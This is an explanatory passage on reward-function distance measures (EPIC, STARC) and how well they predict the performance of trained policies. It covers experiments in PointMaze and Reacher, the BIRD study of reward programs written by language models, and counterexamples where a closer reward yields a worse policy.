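where S' is the next state that the environment produces after action a in state s. V(s) is the expected return, under R, of starting in s and following some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Subtracting V(s) and adding γV(S') removes the shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). Averaging over S' removes the redistribution.

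For the robot with the lamp, averaging over the coin leaves a reward of 1 for red and −1 for green. A robot pressing buttons at random has an expected return of zero from either state, so V is zero and the canonical form is 1 and −1. The learned reward with the buttons swapped has the canonical form −1 and 1. If STARC distances run from 0 to 1, as EPIC distances do, these two rewards are at distance 1. The two rewards that differ only in the lamp are at distance 0.

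A policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward multiplied by a count of how often the policy makes it, with later steps counting for less. The environment's probabilities tie some of these counts together, so changing the policy can change them only in certain directions. STARC in effect drops the part of each reward function that points in directions in which the counts cannot change, then measures the angle between what remains.

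Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in finite environments. A distance of zero means that the rewards rank all policies identically. They also prove that any two sound and complete distances are within a constant factor of each other, so they don't expect anyone to improve on STARC substantially.

The theorems prove that U and L exist but give no general values for them. If U is 50 in some environment, the upper bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.02. STARC's guarantee is better because it concerns the share of the achievable return, but a STARC distance of 0.1 is no easier to convert into a guarantee about a particular robot's performance than an EPIC distance of 0.1.

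Completeness also concerns the worst pair of policies, and training may not produce either of them. In the corridor with B and C swapped, the STARC distance is positive because the two rewards rank parking at B and parking at C in opposite orders. As long as A is free, a well-trained robot still goes there and loses nothing.

### Random environments

To test whether these differences matter in practice, Skalse and colleagues used the 49,152 pairs of random rewards on which DARD did little better than EPIC. The environments had 32 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95. Two rewards drawn at random are nearly always unrelated, so they moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. They measured regret between optimal policies as a share of the range of returns, averaged over both directions.

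The correlation with this regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.778 for EPIC, and 0.618 without any canonicalisation. Removing shaping therefore accounted for more of the improvement than removing redistribution did.

The comparison put EPIC at somewhat of a disadvantage. Skalse and colleagues gave every transition equal weight, even though they had made about 84% of next states practically impossible after any given action. Gleave and colleagues advise against giving such transitions much weight in the coverage distribution. When Skalse and colleagues weighted EPIC's norms by the probability of each transition, its correlation rose to 0.823, closing more than half the gap.

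The choice of norm generally mattered a great deal. Among the 223 measures Skalse and colleagues tried, one variant with EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052. The best result, 0.876, came from a variant that removed shaping but not redistribution, and that weighted transitions by their probability when measuring the final distance. They suggest that this weighting may have much the same effect as removing redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight.

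The test measured regret in the same environment whose dynamics were used to calculate the STARC distances, so it doesn't show how well either distance predicts regret after the environment changes.

### Estimating STARC on a robot arm

In small environments, a program can calculate STARC exactly. For Reacher, the simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples. They compared the true reward, which penalises distance from the target and large movements, with four others. These distances run from 0 to 2:

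| Compared reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | Fairly small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly but fall in far too narrow a range. Two equivalent rewards, which should have a distance of 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90, or 0.45 on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1. In PointMass, a simpler task, EPIC's estimate for equivalent rewards was below 0.001.

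The estimated distances are too large where the correlation should be 1, but the distance to the negative reward, where it should be −1, is too small. The estimates correspond to correlations of 0.60 and −0.46. Independent errors in the two canonical forms would explain both results, because they pull the correlation towards zero. Skalse and colleagues think the distances are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so that every error increases the total, but this wouldn't explain why the distance to the negative reward is too small. With errors of this size, a researcher could use the estimates to rank rewards but couldn't conclude much from any single one.

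### When the environment changes

The main argument for EPIC is that a learned reward may still be used after the environment it was tested in changes. If the robot gains a switch for the lamp, the reference reward and the learned reward with swapped buttons agree about nearly everything that matters. The robot keeps the lamp on under both, and pressing the wrong button loses it only 2 per step, while the lamp makes a difference of 200. EPIC's distance of 0.01 describes this situation well, but the STARC distance of 1 from the old environment does not.

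Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics but favor opposite directions under another. On a slippery grid, a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. One reward assigns 1 to each of these rightward moves. The other assigns −1 to moving straight right and 2 to either diagonal, which also averages 1. Both assign the opposite values to leftward moves, so they are equivalent on the slippery grid. If the grid dries and every move goes straight, the robot does best by going right under the first reward and left under the second.

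Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation. STARC needs only samples from the environment, not a description of how it works, and a researcher who cares about a different environment can sample that one. This is a good answer if the other environment already exists or a simulator can imitate it. It doesn't help when nobody has foreseen the change or when collecting samples would be dangerous.

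STARC's lower bound on regret also can't hold for all environments at once. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can provide such a bound. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever the robot does, every policy has the same expected return, so the regret is zero however much the rewards differ.

The EPIC shortcut also needs only a set of images with separate human labels, whereas STARC needs the expected return under the labels, and therefore labels on what happens after each state. A researcher who has labelled every step of 100 rollouts could estimate that return. But if the rollouts come from a policy that acts at random, a robot like the humanoid would almost never kneel, so nearly all the labels would be zero.

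## Does the distance predict how trained policies perform?

In their survey, Yu and colleagues treat a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. Experiments with trained policies only partly support this. In PointMaze, policies trained on rewards close to the true one mostly did well, and those trained on distant rewards did badly. In a much larger test from October 2026, the distance had almost no relation to how well the policies did.

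### Close and distant rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on each PointMaze reward, with nine training runs per reward, and measured their average return by the true reward. They then moved the wall and trained more policies in the changed maze, still using the rewards learned in the original one. Returns in this task are negative, so closer to zero is better. The distances below are those under random coverage:

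| Reward | Distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparison | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Policies trained on the two close rewards did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the two distant rewards did very poorly. This was also true when the wall was moved so that a policy from the original maze would have run straight into it. So the distances measured in one maze were informative about how policies would perform in another.

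With only four learned rewards, though, the two successful ones would be the two closest one time in six even if distance and success were unrelated. Mirage, the reward with a deliberately hidden error, had a smaller distance than any of the four under random coverage, yet the policy trained on it was one of the worst.

Gleave and colleagues also saved the learned reward functions at intervals during training and trained a policy on each saved version. The distance closely tracked the policies' regret. This adds many data points, but a reward function generally improves during training, so almost any measure of its progress might have tracked the regret too.

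Moving the wall reversed the order of the three good rewards. Policies trained on the preference reward had an average return of −5.0 (95% interval −5.2 to −4.9), compared with −6.6 (−7.1 to −5.8) for policies trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward must therefore have stopped short of the optimum, and the slightly wrong preference reward led to a higher return with the same amount of training.

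### Good policies alongside faulty rewards

The adversarial methods in PointMaze train a policy at the same time as the reward. These policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the original policies' transitions but not on those of an untrained policy.

The large distances were a false alarm for someone who only needs the original policy, since that policy works. But they would have been a useful warning for someone who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps with a better training algorithm or a different robot, because watching the original policy would have misled that person about the reward.

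*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* studies this kind of failure with rewards learned from pairwise preferences, which a program generated from a known true reward. The researchers compared the policy trained alongside each reward with a new policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of preference collection, keeping the total number of preferences the same. More training between rounds improved the original policy but made new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the preferences came to cover mostly good running, so the reward was a poor guide for a robot that couldn't yet run.

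The same paper shows how such a reward can fail in a simpler environment, a 20-by-20 grid whose two halves are joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in one half. The original policies rarely visited the other half, so the learned reward there was largely guesswork and sometimes had false peaks higher than any reward in the familiar half. Some new policies went to those peaks and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks lowered the peaks, and all the new policies then did at least as well as the original ones.

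The paper also compared EPIC distance with retraining in a different environment, a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. After 400,000 steps of training, the distance began to rise, but new policies trained on the learned reward did not get worse. Small, scattered errors in the learned reward could explain this. Suppose it is correct in the corner but has random errors in the other 99 squares, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With all squares weighted equally, its distance from the true reward is about 0.23. Doubling the errors raises the distance to 0.38, but even then an error would have to be ten standard deviations above the mean to match the corner's reward, so the best policy is still to go to the corner and stay there.

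In that grid, the distance correctly measured a decline in the reward's accuracy, but the decline did not affect behaviour. Conversely, a false peak in the reward can ruin behaviour while barely changing the distance.

### Rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (BIRD) provides a much larger test. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as a short program, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the program after receiving feedback on the result. The reference was each benchmark task's own hand-written reward, which the language model does not see.

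The BIRD team measured EPIC distances for four published methods, which differ mainly in how they judge a reward:

- Eureka writes a batch of rewards in each round and keeps the one whose policy performs best on the task.
- RDA has a vision-language model rate images of each policy's behaviour.
- The Gran Turismo method has AI models compare policies in pairs.
- CARD writes one reward per round and checks whether it ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.

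Each method ran for five rounds with ten random seeds on each of 14 tasks, giving up to 2,800 reward functions in total. Ten were Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm does things like opening a drawer, and four were MuJoCo tasks, which involve running, hopping, swimming and reaching. For each task, the team took 1,024 transitions from a competent policy and used 128 samples for canonicalisation.

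| Tasks | Average distance from the reference | Random rewards | Rank correlation of distance with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | About 0.2 for three methods, 0.3 for Gran Turismo | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| MuJoCo | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 | +0.08 |

The written rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, so they were clearly related to it. But within a task, a reward's distance from the reference barely predicted how well the policy trained on it would score. The correlation between distance and score ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 across individual tasks.

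Revising the rewards improved the policies without moving the rewards towards the reference. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the average distance rose for every method, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one, whereas chance alone would produce no more than about one in each direction. On MuJoCo, the distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, and stayed flat for the Gran Turismo method. It fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been almost as far from the reference as random ones.

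### Why the relation might be so weak

BIRD's analysis used only the best reward from each round, so it included few very bad rewards, which makes any correlation harder to see. In one Eureka round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%, and only the reward that produced the 89% policy was kept. The published methods had also nearly solved six of the ten Meta-World tasks, so there was little difference in score left to predict on those tasks. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues compared rewards ranging from identical to unrelated in random environments, and EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78.

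A narrow range of distances is probably not the whole explanation. If two quantities have a correlation r and a researcher keeps only cases where the first quantity has u times its usual spread, the correlation becomes

r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If distance and score had a straight-line relation with even scatter and a correlation of −0.8 over all rewards, cutting the spread of distances to a quarter would weaken the correlation to −0.32. The spread would have to be about 17 times narrower to weaken it to −0.08. The distances on MuJoCo also varied quite widely, and the correlation there was no better.

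Another likely problem is that the sampled transitions came from policies that could already do the task, while most of the trained policies were trained from scratch. Suppose a competent robot spends 5% of its steps approaching a peg, 45% carrying it and 50% with the peg in place. The reference reward rises evenly from 0 to 2 during the approach, then is 5 while the robot carries the peg and 10 once the peg is in place. A second reward is the same except that it stays at 0 during the approach. If both rewards depend only on the current state, the distance between them is just 0.04, but a robot learning from the second reward gets no help finding the peg.

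Still, transitions from an expert policy were enough to rank the four learned rewards in PointMaze, though not to expose Mirage.

The benchmark score also measures something different from the reference reward. On Meta-World, the score is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds on at least one step, while the reference gives partial credit for reaching, grasping and placing. On the running tasks, the score is the distance travelled, while the reference rewards speed and penalises effort. A reward without the effort penalty is further from the reference, but could easily make the robot travel further. The theorems about EPIC concern return under the reference, so it would be fairer to test whether EPIC distance predicts that return. The BIRD team recorded it for every policy in its main experiments, so a similar analysis might not require much new training.

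Neither measure fully captures what people want. Two members of the team rated clips of the trained policies for how fully they completed the task. The rank correlation between these ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World and 0.57 on MuJoCo. On two humanoid tasks outside the EPIC analysis, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward needed to count as a success. The raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A learned reward at distance 0 from such a reference reward would also reward these movements.

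EPIC can also report a large distance where there is no practical difference. Suppose one program calculates a robot's forward speed from its change in position, x' − x, and another reads the same speed from a sensor after the step. The two rewards agree on every step the robot can take. But canonicalisation averages over jumps to random positions, so if x̄ is the average position, the first reward becomes

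(x' − x) + γ(x̄ − x') − (x̄ − x) = (1 − γ)x' + constant

This now rewards *position*, while the second reward still rewards speed because it depends only on the state after the step. If speed and position are unrelated in the sample, the EPIC distance between them is 0.71. Three of BIRD's four MuJoCo references reward forward speed, so choices like this in the written programs could have added a lot of noise to the distances.

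A policy's score may also depend partly on earlier rewards, because RDA starts each new policy from the best one found so far.

### Some rewards are easier to learn from

Training time is limited, so a policy's performance depends on how quickly it learns good behaviour from the reward. Potential shaping can greatly change that speed, but EPIC distance is designed to be unaffected by shaping.

Three reward functions at EPIC distance 0 from one another can differ in how easily a robot learns from them. Suppose a robot starts on square 0 of a line and the first reward function gives it a reward only on square 20. If it always moves right from square 0 and otherwise moves left or right at random, it takes 400 steps on average to reach square 20, and until then it has no evidence that right is better than left. The second function adds shaping with a potential equal to the square number and γ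 = 0.99, so a step right earns 1.98 more than a step left from the same square, and the robot can learn from its first few moves. The third reverses the sign of the potential, so the robot's early rewards favor moving left, away from square 20.

In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues found that policies trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6. When they shaped that reward according to the distance to the goal, the average rose to 12.0, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0. EPIC distance alone could not have predicted this 25% improvement. Shaping did not help in Reacher, where the return was 78.4 with shaping and 82.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

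A reward can also be hard to learn from for reasons other than shaping. In MountainCar with its default graphics, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward peaked roughly where it should, near the top of the hill, but varied so irregularly along the way that they couldn't train a successful policy on it. With realistic textures and goal-baseline regularisation, the reward followed the slope of the hill more closely and training succeeded.

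Ease of learning probably explains a good part of BIRD's result. The team used a modest training algorithm because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Most of the searches also selected rewards by how well their policies did after this limited training, so they favoured rewards that were easy to learn from. The BIRD paper credits Singh and colleagues with arguing in 2009 that the best reward for training an agent may differ from the measure its designer cares about.

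Ignoring shaping still makes sense for judging which behavior a reward incentivizes, but less sense for predicting what a particular algorithm will achieve in a million steps. That prediction would require a separate measure of how easy the reward is to learn from.

### A closer reward with a worse policy

Even perfect training wouldn't make the distance a reliable guide. Suppose a person labels 50 states as goals and 50 as non-goals, and two learned rewards give these values:

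| | Goal states | Non-goal states | Correlation with labels | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | All 1 | 49 at 0, one at 2 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Reward B | 25 at 1, 25 at 0.5 | 25 at 0.4, 25 at 0 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Reward A averages 1 on goal states and 0.04 on the others, with an overall standard deviation of 0.519, so its correlation is 0.5 × 0.96/0.519 = 0.92. Reward B averages 0.75 on goal states and 0.2 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.356, so its correlation is 0.5 × 0.55/0.356 = 0.77.

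Reward A is much closer to the labels than reward B, but its optimal policy is worse if the robot can reach any state and stay there. The optimal policy for A is to go to the one non-goal state worth 2 under A and stay there. According to the labels, the robot earns nothing once it arrives, which is the worst possible result. The optimal policy for B is to go to a goal state worth 1 and stay there, which is the best possible result under the labels.

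This is another counterexample to Rocamonde and colleagues' claim that the quality of the optimal policy depends entirely on the correlation. Labelling more states wouldn't necessarily help. With 5,000 goal states and 5,000 non-goal states, a single non-goal state worth 2 would put reward A at a distance of only 0.02 from the labels, and reward A's optimal policy would be just as bad.

The result also depends on which states the robot can reach. If it can't reach the state worth 2, reward A also leads it to a goal state, and reward B can be the worse of the two. Suppose the robot is in a non-goal state worth 0.4 under reward B. It can stay there permanently or attempt a jump. The jump is equally likely to put it permanently in a goal state worth 0.5 under reward B or a non-goal state worth 0. Under reward B, staying yields 0.4 per step and jumping yields 0.25 on average, so the robot stays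 and never reaches a goal. Under reward A, staying yields 0 and jumping yields 0.5 on average, so it correctly jumps.

A weak training algorithm might never find the state worth 2, so a policy trained on reward A could look excellent. A better algorithm or a longer training run would be more likely to find that state and produce a policy that fails.
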